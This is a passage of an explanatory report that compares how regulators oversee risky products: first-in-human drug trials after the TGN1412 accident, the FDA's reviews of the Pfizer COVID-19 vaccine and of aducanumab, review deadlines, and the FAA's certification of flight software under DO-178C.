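Tests on human blood cells had also been reassuring. After the accident, British government scientists found that the antibody caused a strong release of cytokines only if they presented it to the cells in certain ways, such as by fixing it to a plastic surface, and not when it floated freely in the dish. There had been some warnings, however. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in the monkeys, similar antibodies had caused cytokine release in some patients, and TeGenero's brochure mentioned cytokine release as a possibility.

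### Starting from the lowest active dose

An alternative is to start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, wanted or unwanted. Attarwala lists MABEL among the methods used to set the London dose, but the calculation in Sims shows that the dose came from the monkey data.

Sims made two estimates. The first started from a laboratory finding that the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had developed TGN1412 made human T cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A 70 kg man has roughly 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so about 0.25 mg of antibody would produce that concentration. She put the corresponding dose at about 0.003 mg/kg, a thirtieth of what the volunteers received. The estimate is rough because nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength.

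Her second estimate asked how much antibody would occupy 10% of the CD28 receptors, and came to about 0.001 mg/kg. In the simplest model of binding, the occupied share depends on the concentration of the drug, *C*, and on the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, *K*:

occupied share = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

The expert group that investigated the accident for the British government calculated that the London dose had occupied about 86 to 91% of the receptors, according to *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*. At 91% occupancy, *C* is about ten times *K*. At 10%, *C* is one-ninth of *K*, about 90 times lower than at 91%. Dividing the 0.1 mg/kg dose by 90 gives about 0.0011 mg/kg, very close to Sims's figure.

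*Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured the share of receptors occupied in the laboratory and found a lower figure, about 45 to 80%. With that range, the same formula gives a starting dose of 0.003 to 0.014 mg/kg. Even with this considerable uncertainty about the binding, the volunteers received at least seven times too much.

A calculation based on biological activity can also fail if the laboratory test misses the activity that matters, as the tests with free-floating antibody did. A calculation based on receptor occupancy is less prone to this problem because it does not require predicting what the drug will do after it binds. A Russian-backed company later resumed human trials of the same antibody, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose and raising the dose slowly, without another cytokine storm.

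Researchers can also compare the two methods. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports that, for this antibody against tumours, the lowest active dose came to 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the animal method gave 3.2, so the researchers chose 3. For TGN1412, the animal method with its minimum safety factor gave a dose more than 500 times higher than either of Sims's estimates. That gap would have been a reason to doubt the monkey results before anybody received the drug.

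### One person first

The government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine at Sheffield University, made 22 recommendations (Day, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, 2006). The group found the preclinical testing at fault even though TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements (Pharmafile, *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials*, 2006). Enforcing the existing rules more diligently would not have prevented the accident.

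Duff's group wanted sponsors to calculate the starting dose by several methods and begin from the lowest result. It also wanted regulators to have access to independent specialists and companies to share safety information, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Its simplest recommendation, for trials like the one at Northwick Park, was to give one person the first dose and then wait long enough for a reaction to develop. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* listed this among the interim proposals, which the final report kept.

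Dosing one person first works even if every earlier prediction was wrong. Nobody has to know why the monkeys misled TeGenero to see that the first man is ill. How many people it protects depends on how common the reaction is. Suppose that each dose independently has the same chance of causing a serious reaction, and that staff treat the other five only if the first person stays well. The expected number of people harmed is then:

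| Chance of a reaction | All six dosed together | One first, then the other five |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Treating one volunteer first would have spared five of the six London volunteers, but it makes almost no difference when one dose in ten causes harm. One volunteer staying well after a dose is also very weak evidence of safety. Sponsors therefore combine this precaution with small groups and gradual dose increases. *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of the eNAMPT-Neutralizing ALT-100 Mab in Healthy Volunteers* describes a trial of the antibody ALT-100 in which 32 people were split into four groups at rising doses, and staff treated two people in each group before the other six.

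A pause between doses protects later participants only if the harm appears during the pause. Fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in several animal species at 100 times the human dose, and investigators had noticed no liver damage in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In a longer trial in 1993, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week, so a pause of a few days after the first dose would not have revealed the danger. Attarwala recounts that the investigators stopped the drug for everybody, but seven patients went on to develop severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived only after transplants.

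### European guidance and the American changes of 2026

The EMA issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. It asked sponsors to identify what made a drug risky, such as a new mode of action or doubt about the animal model, to take the lowest active dose into account, and to leave time between dosing the first participants. Sponsors may depart from an EMA guideline if they can justify doing so, so *Beyond Body Weight* slightly overstates the guidance when it says it mandated these methods for high-risk biological drugs.

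In January 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug designed to raise the levels of cannabis-like substances that the body makes. Other companies had already tested drugs with the same target in people. Earlier groups in the trial had taken single doses without serious trouble. The volunteers who fell ill were taking repeated daily doses, so starting the trial with a cautious dose did not protect them. The clinic dosed the rest of the group again the morning after the first man went to hospital.

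The EMA revised the guideline in 2017 to cover later steps, and the revision took effect on 1 February 2018. The guideline now also addresses trials that combine single doses, repeated doses and other stages in one protocol, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Under the guideline, sponsors should consider treating one person first in each new group. They should also set a maximum exposure and write stopping rules in advance, and review the results before each dose increase. Revised international standards of good clinical practice, which took effect in the European Union in July 2025, deal mainly with how sponsors manage and monitor trials and leave these steps in place.

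The main American change affects the period before the first dose. In June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up clinical research and bring early trials back from countries such as China and Australia. On 15 September the FDA (2026) announced the final design of the programme's Expedited IND Pilot. Drug companies will work with research institutions on their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives, before the 30-day period begins. The agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

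The pilot does not change the FDA's power to order a hold, as Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* explains. It may make the 30-day default safer, since reviewers will have seen much of the evidence before the 30 days begin. Two further ideas could change the system more. The FDA may later accredit institutions that show good scientific and regulatory judgment, and it has proposed an alternative to the IND for some phase 1 trials in its 2027 budget request. If the FDA came to rely on accredited institutions, their independence would matter a great deal, because they would be assessing applications they had helped to prepare.

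The department hopes to cut as much as a year from early development. Harpreet Singh, a former director of an FDA cancer division, doubts that faster review alone can achieve this. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*, she says the longest delays in early trials occur at the hospitals and clinics that run them.

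## Two drug decisions: a COVID-19 vaccine and aducanumab

In December 2020 the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after receiving the request. Six months later, after working closely with Biogen for two years, it approved the company's Alzheimer's treatment aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm. Most specialists consider the vaccine decision sound. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest at the aducanumab approval, and Biogen has since stopped selling the drug.

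### Criteria set before the results

On 30 June 2020, about four weeks before Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial, the FDA published the result it would expect from a COVID-19 vaccine. *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) set a minimum efficacy of 50% in a placebo-controlled trial. Efficacy is the proportion of cases that vaccination prevents. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in a vaccinated group of the same size, efficacy is 50%.

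A vaccine could show 50% efficacy in a small trial by luck. The FDA therefore also expected the lower end of the statistical range around the estimate to exceed 30% (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, noted that naming an efficacy figure in advance appeared to set a precedent. The agency dropped the 50% threshold from later guidance.

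In October the FDA added criteria for emergency use authorisation, which lets people use an unapproved product during a public health emergency. The law requires only that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA wanted more for a vaccine that hundreds of millions of healthy people might take. Companies had to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose. This would give investigators time to notice reactions that appear weeks after an injection and to see whether protection faded quickly. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group.

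The two-month rule made it unlikely that any company could get a vaccine authorised before the presidential election on 3 November. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes reports that the White House had blocked the stricter criteria. The FDA disclosed some of the criteria in briefing papers for an advisory meeting, and hours later published the full guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). Two administration officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance. Ten days later Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up.

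Neither document was legally binding, but companies followed them because the agency that wrote them would also decide on their applications. The FDA's vaccine advisers discussed the criteria in public on 22 October, before the companies had any results, so nobody at the meeting could know which company a stricter or looser rule would favour. According to slides from the FDA (2020), the advisers broadly agreed that the October standards should be a minimum, and some worried that two months was too short.

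### Three weeks from request to authorisation

Pfizer ran phases 2 and 3 as one trial. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of the technology behind the vaccines, reports that investigators at 152 sites randomly assigned half the participants to receive two doses of vaccine 21 days apart and the other half to receive a placebo. Combining the phases removed the pause between them but kept the measurements from each. Pfizer raised the planned number of participants from 30,000 to 44,000 during the trial, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. Manufacturers also began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked money without endangering patients.

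The vaccine had fast-track status, which lets a company submit finished parts of its file while still working on the rest. So FDA reviewers could read the laboratory, manufacturing and early clinical data before the main result existed.

That result was unusually clear. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives 43,548 participants in all, with 8 cases of COVID-19 among the 17,411 vaccinated people in the main analysis and 162 among the 17,511 who received a placebo:

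efficacy = 1 − (8 / 17,411) ÷ (162 / 17,511) ≈ 0.95

The statistical range for the vaccine's efficacy was 90.3% to 97.6%. If 56 of the same 170 cases had been in the vaccine group and 114 in a placebo group of equal size, efficacy would have been 51%, with a lower bound of roughly 32%, and the vaccine would still have narrowly met the FDA's criteria. Because the FDA had published those criteria in June, anyone could see that the actual result was far above them.

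Pfizer requested authorisation on 20 November. FDA staff checked the integrity of the clinical data and Pfizer's calculations, and ran additional analyses of the datasets themselves. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum* (2020) lists separate reviewers for data integrity, labelling and the monitoring of research sites. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, calls such independent analysis an important check because it sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. The FDA published its analysis of the vaccine on 8 December, two days before its advisers met, and it largely agreed with the companies' analysis, according to Oakes (2020) in *VRBPAC to hear of high*.

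An advisory committee consists mainly of outside specialists whom the FDA asks for an opinion, usually at a public meeting. Its votes do not bind the agency. On 10 December the vaccine committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*). Most of those who did not vote yes later said they objected only to including 16- and 17-year-olds, according to RAPS. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day and kept the age limit at 16.

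To decide quickly, the FDA mainly gave up follow-up time. It had a large randomised trial with a result that chance could not explain, but it knew little about how long protection lasted or about reactions too rare for the trial to reveal. The agency granted full approval in August 2021, when it had about six months of follow-up for many participants.

### How doctors found the heart inflammation

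Authorisation made the missing information harder to collect. At the December meeting, the FDA asked its advisers how Pfizer could continue the blinded comparison once people could get the vaccine outside the trial. There was no good way to do this, because investigators could hardly ask volunteers to go without an effective vaccine in a pandemic. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a review written as vaccination began, noted that vaccinating the placebo group would make a long-term double-blind study impossible.

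The most important side effect to emerge later was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affected young men and teenage boys within days of the second dose. Matthew Oster and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, counted about 106 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys of 16 and 17 (one in 9,400). Some 21,700 people received the vaccine in the trial, few of them teenagers. Even if all of them had been boys of 16 and 17, investigators should have expected only two or three cases.

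Israel vaccinated its population early, and its health ministry reported a cluster of cases in the spring of 2021. American military doctors also noticed cases. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These reports help identify possible side effects, but a heart problem that follows an injection may be a coincidence, and many cases go unreported. CDC staff therefore compared the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect in people of the same age and sex without vaccination.

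They had a second system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the electronic records of several large healthcare organisations. Researchers could use it to count cases whether or not a doctor had suspected the vaccine. Nicola Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, compared people in the first weeks after a dose with similar people whose last dose was less recent. Among those aged 12 to 39, they estimated about six extra cases per million doses in the first week.

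The FDA added a warning about myocarditis on 25 June 2021, six months after authorisation. By then Americans had received about 300 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and Moderna's similar one. The agency and the CDC concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risk, and most patients recovered quickly. This surveillance worked because myocarditis is a recognised diagnosis with a known background rate, and because health records showed who had been vaccinated and when.

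### Two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers thought clearing the plaques would slow the disease, but several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. In 2015 Biogen started two phase 3 trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which each enrolled about 1,640 people with early Alzheimer's.

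In March 2019 the independent committee monitoring the data reported that the trials were unlikely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both. The forecast used data up to December 2018. When Biogen added the next three months of data, the two trials showed different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% faster than those on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance.

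Biogen argued that a change to the protocol had allowed more patients in EMERGE to receive the full dose for long enough. This was plausible, but the company had found the explanation after seeing the results, and an analyst who divides up a failed trial in enough ways can usually find a group that did well. A third trial would have tested the explanation, but it would have taken years, and patients with early disease would have become too ill to benefit in that time.

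The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials because a single success can be luck. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial plus other supporting evidence would become the default. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the agency would have seen a successful trial without the conflicting result from ENGAGE.

### A year of joint work

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents to reconstruct what followed.

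They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year before Biogen completed its application in July 2020. The true number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record. Biogen kept the notes of the joint working meetings and sent them to the agency, but nobody wrote an official account of at least 66 of the other contacts.

FDA statisticians took part in the group's meetings at first. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The group stopped inviting the statisticians in about October, after they had raised their concerns.

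The neuroscience office and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. Normally the company and the FDA each write their own, as they had for an earlier meeting of the same committee in 2018. Only the FDA's cancer office had used joint documents before. It had done so nine times, when its reviewers agreed with each other. The statisticians learned of the joint document two or three days before their comments were due. FDA staff also asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it to the company's part of the document, where advisers would have read it as Biogen's view.

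An internal FDA review in May 2021 concluded that working closely with Biogen before the application was appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment, although the contact "exceeded the norm in some respects". The same review found the joint document inappropriate because of the disagreement among staff. The committees' report criticises the collaboration more severely, noting that the FDA agreed to it in June 2019, before the analyses that supposedly justified it. Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run", but the agency still described the combined data as incomplete and partly contradictory.

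Pfizer also consulted the FDA throughout its vaccine trial, so frequent contact alone does not distinguish the two cases. But the agency had published its criteria for the vaccine before anybody saw the data. With aducanumab, the officials who would recommend a decision spent a year helping the company interpret results that both already had, so they were partly assessing their own work when the application arrived.

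### From the advisers' vote to accelerated approval

On 6 November 2020 the advisory committee considered whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given the result of ENGAGE. Ten of its 11 members said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA kept considering ordinary approval until April 2021, when an internal council of senior experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, a route it had created in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The route saves years when the surrogate is good, as with the amount of HIV in the blood, which predicts quite well whether a patient will develop AIDS.

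For aducanumab, the surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaque. The FDA had written in its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such a change would predict a benefit. Dunn had told the advisers in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA did not call them back to discuss this use of amyloid, and it had not put the question to its internal council. At a briefing on 26 April, most senior officials supported accelerated approval. The director of the statistics office dissented, arguing that the evidence could not support approval of any kind.

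The agency told the congressional committees that three drug programmes, including two for drugs not yet approved, had by then linked a reduction in plaque to slower decline. Some of those data had appeared only after the advisers met. The strongest evidence against the link was the ENGAGE trial, in which aducanumab also cleared plaque but did not slow patients' decline.

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. FDA staff had suggested the broad wording. Biogen's planners worried that it went beyond the evidence, but company documents record that there was "NO plan to push back". A month after the approval, following criticism from doctors, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label.

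### Medicare limits and withdrawal from sale

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. It had estimated that the drug might earn up to $18 billion a year. About 35% of patients on the high dose in the trials had developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms but occasionally serious. Several large hospitals declined to give the drug, and insurers resisted paying for it. It earned $3 million in 2021, and Biogen cut the price by about half from 1 January 2022. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited payment to patients in approved studies.

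The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA's review is not rigorous enough. They played that role with aducanumab, because American patients could hardly get the drug without a doctor to administer it and an insurer to pay for it.

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy. The trial therefore ended before it could settle whether aducanumab worked.

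Later evidence partly supported the FDA's reasoning about plaque. Lecanemab, a similar antibody from Biogen and Eisai, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of 1,795 people and received full approval in 2023. Removing amyloid can evidently help some patients a little. But this does not show that aducanumab helped patients, or that the FDA had good enough grounds in June 2021 to expect that it would.

The congressional staff recommended that the FDA record all its substantive dealings with sponsors, write rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The FDA told ABC News that it had based the approval on a scientific evaluation of the data and had already begun making changes consistent with the recommendations. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also makes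 it easier to withdraw a drug if the company neglects that trial.

### Company fees and review deadlines

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and in return promises to meet targets for speed. It aims to decide on 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Since 2012, this period has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete for drugs with a new active substance. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

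A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it. But the agency depends on total fee revenue, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with the industry. The current agreement expires in September 2027. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs. They now cover roughly two-thirds of its work on human medicines. In the year to September 2026, the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA continued many reviews with fees it had already collected, but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

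If the FDA misses a target date, the company still can't sell the drug, and the agency faces no legal penalty. Officials still have strong reasons to decide on time, because the company, its investors and patients' groups are all waiting for a decision by that date. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) investigated whether this pressure led to worse decisions. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, checking which ones companies later withdrew for safety reasons and which received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

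In their first version, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others. FDA analysts said that they could not reproduce these numbers. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told reporters that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready and could refuse one if there was any question about safety, according to CTV News. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported another official's objection that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal and would indicate little about pressure.

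Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black box warnings, and said that the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% (about 13) had problems, compared with 5% (about 11) of the 226 others. With so few problem cases, a dispute over a handful of labels can change the result considerably. The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently, since only 28% of the drugs in the corrected study counted as near a deadline.

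In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems afterwards. Advisory committee records suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and left out other likely causes of safety problems. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the original study, so neither side was neutral.

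It is also hard to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the drug itself. Drugs with worrying data are more likely to cause safety problems later, and they also take longer to review, so a decision is more likely to come close to the deadline. The studies are a reason for caution about deadlines, but they do not establish that deadlines cause unsafe approvals.

Aducanumab fits the pattern that worried Carpenter. The FDA extended its review by three months and approved the drug on the last day of the extension. It had considered the ordinary route for nine months, then settled on the accelerated one within three weeks of the council's unfavourable opinion. Officials could also have met the deadline by refusing the application, so the deadline does not explain why they approved it. It may explain why they did not go back to the advisers about the surrogate, which would have required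 another public meeting.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much shorter review target for some products that serve a national interest, such as domestic manufacturing or a lower price. Under its national priority vouchers, it aims to decide within one or two months of receiving a complete application. Companies must send much of the material in advance, as Pfizer did. The vaccine review suggests that one or two months can be enough when the evidence is clear and most of the file has already arrived. The aducanumab reviewers had neither advantage, and they were still divided after two years of work on the data.

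### Public advice and published refusals

The FDA held far fewer advisory committee meetings in 2025 than in 2024. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs, partly because companies and the agency spent so much time preparing for them. The aducanumab vote shows that a committee cannot stop an approval, but because the vote was public, hospitals, insurers and Congress knew how little outside support the decision had.

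The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports when it approves a drug with a new active substance, so outsiders could read the statisticians' objections to aducanumab. It has also become more open about refusals. When it turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the faults and possible remedies. Until recently the FDA treated these letters as confidential, and investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

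Companies often chose to announce little. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015), then at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no release, and in 13 others the release included none of the reasons in the letter. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 old letters, most for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs that remained unapproved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets before publication. A company that receives a refusal can now learn from its competitors' mistakes, and investors can check its account of the decision against the FDA's letter.

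## How aviation software is certified before it flies

The FDA judges a medicine mainly by what happens to the patients who take it. The FAA cannot judge flight software by results alone, because the failures that matter most are too rare to turn up in any test a manufacturer could afford. FAA engineers agree a plan with the developer at the start and then check the evidence that the developer has followed it. They do not normally run their own test programme on the code.

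### The agreed rules and the hazard analysis

A manufacturer that wants a type certificate first agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet. These are normally the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application, so the requirements stay the same while engineers are building the aircraft. If the design has a novel feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA adds special conditions. Because the FAA writes these conditions in advance, they are limited by what people know about the technology at the time. The FAA issued special conditions in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Two of those batteries failed in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the aircraft.

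The manufacturer also proposes how it will show that it has met each rule, by analysis, inspection, ground test or flight test. Meanwhile, its safety engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped, gave wrong information or acted when it should not, and rank the failures by severity. A minor failure gives the crew a little more work. A major one significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill or seriously injure a few of those on board, and a catastrophic one would kill many, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

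The worse the result, the rarer it has to be. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

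1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was a round guess, so the result is a design target and not a measurement.

### Software levels

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a switch will fail from how often similar parts have failed. They cannot do this for software, because it does not wear out. Its faults are present from the day they are written and stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. The hazard ranking therefore determines how much care the developer must take with the software, expressed as a level from A to E. The levels come from DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by RTCA, an American non-profit in which companies and government agencies write technical standards together.

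| Level | Worst result of a failure | How often that result may occur, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | More than 1 in 100,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

The frequencies apply to the failure of the whole system, including its hardware. DO-178C gives no failure rate for the software itself.

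An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the source code matches the design. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of its objectives, compared with 18 at level B.

Companies cannot sell an aircraft without a certificate, but using the DO-178C software standard to get one is optional. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. A developer that chooses it should meet every objective for the software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and adds that any alternative must make the software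 equally safe. Most companies use the standard because they know the authorities will accept it.

### The plan and the four reviews

The developer sets out its approach in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. This plan describes the system, gives the software level and the reasons for it, and explains how the developer will meet each objective. Like the FDA's meeting with a sponsor before phase 3, it brings out disagreements about methods while the methods are still easy to change.

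The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) set out four reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement. At the planning review, the authority asks whether the developer would meet the standard if it followed its plans. At the development review, held when at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready, the authority checks whether programmers are following those plans. At least half of the test data should exist by the verification review. The final review comes after the developer has built the version it intends to fly. By then the developer should have dealt with every open problem report, and its records should match that version.

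Reviewers cannot read everything, so they check samples. They may follow one requirement through to a test result, interview the programmers or watch a test. If the developer has missed an objective, they record a "finding", and the developer must correct the problem before approval. They may also record an "observation", which is a suggestion for improvement that the developer may ignore.

In 2017, the FAA dropped the fixed list of four reviews from its guidelines to make reviews more flexible. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of reviews, "if any", depends on the software level, how new the technology is and how experienced the developer is. Many engineers still plan their work around the four stages. The guidelines include an optional worksheet on which a project can score up to 212 points. FAA involvement is high for a level A project with fewer than 80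 points and medium for one with more than 130. It is always low for level D projects.

This directs scarce staff to inexperienced companies, but it gives little weight to novelty. A project loses at most 10 points for a very new design, so an established manufacturer could try something nobody had flown before and still score well above 130. The largest block, 55 points, concerns the designees who check work on the FAA's behalf. Many of them are the manufacturer's own employees, an arrangement that was severely criticized after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

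### One requirement, from specification to test

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing. They cut the lift, so the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels and the brakes can grip. If they rose just before touchdown, the aircraft could drop out of the air. A false command would be catastrophic, so the software that commands them is level A. The following example simplifies the logic on the Airbus A320.

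The system requirement is that the spoilers extend only if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. A computer has no direct way to know that it is on the ground, so the software requirement has to define this. Suppose the engineers decide that either of two signs will do: both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. More detailed requirements then tell the programmer, for instance, how long a sensor must hold a reading before the software accepts it. The programmer writes:

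`if armed and (compressed or turning): extend_spoilers()`

The developer records the links between the system requirements, the software requirements, the code and the tests. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented and code that can't be traced to a requirement. Such code may do something nobody asked for.

Testers write their tests from the requirements because, if they worked from the code, they would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had written, including the mistakes. They try speeds just below, at and just above 72 knots, and feed in bad data, such as the signal from a broken sensor.

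The developer then measures which parts of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers call this structural coverage, and DO-178C demands more of it at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, each decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the spoiler code:

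| Test | Armed | Legs compressed | Wheels turning | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and they give different results. In the same way, tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of the landing-gear legs, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of the wheels.

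The stricter measure can catch a dangerous mistake. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the spoilers would extend as soon as the pilot armed them, even in flight. A tester could satisfy level B with two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, and the faulty program would pass both. It would fail test 3, in which the pilot has armed the spoilers and the aircraft is still in the air.

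Coverage cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. One main leg touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough. The software worked as specified, but it did not register that the aircraft was on the ground, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also cited design features that had limited the braking.

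### From prototype to official test flights

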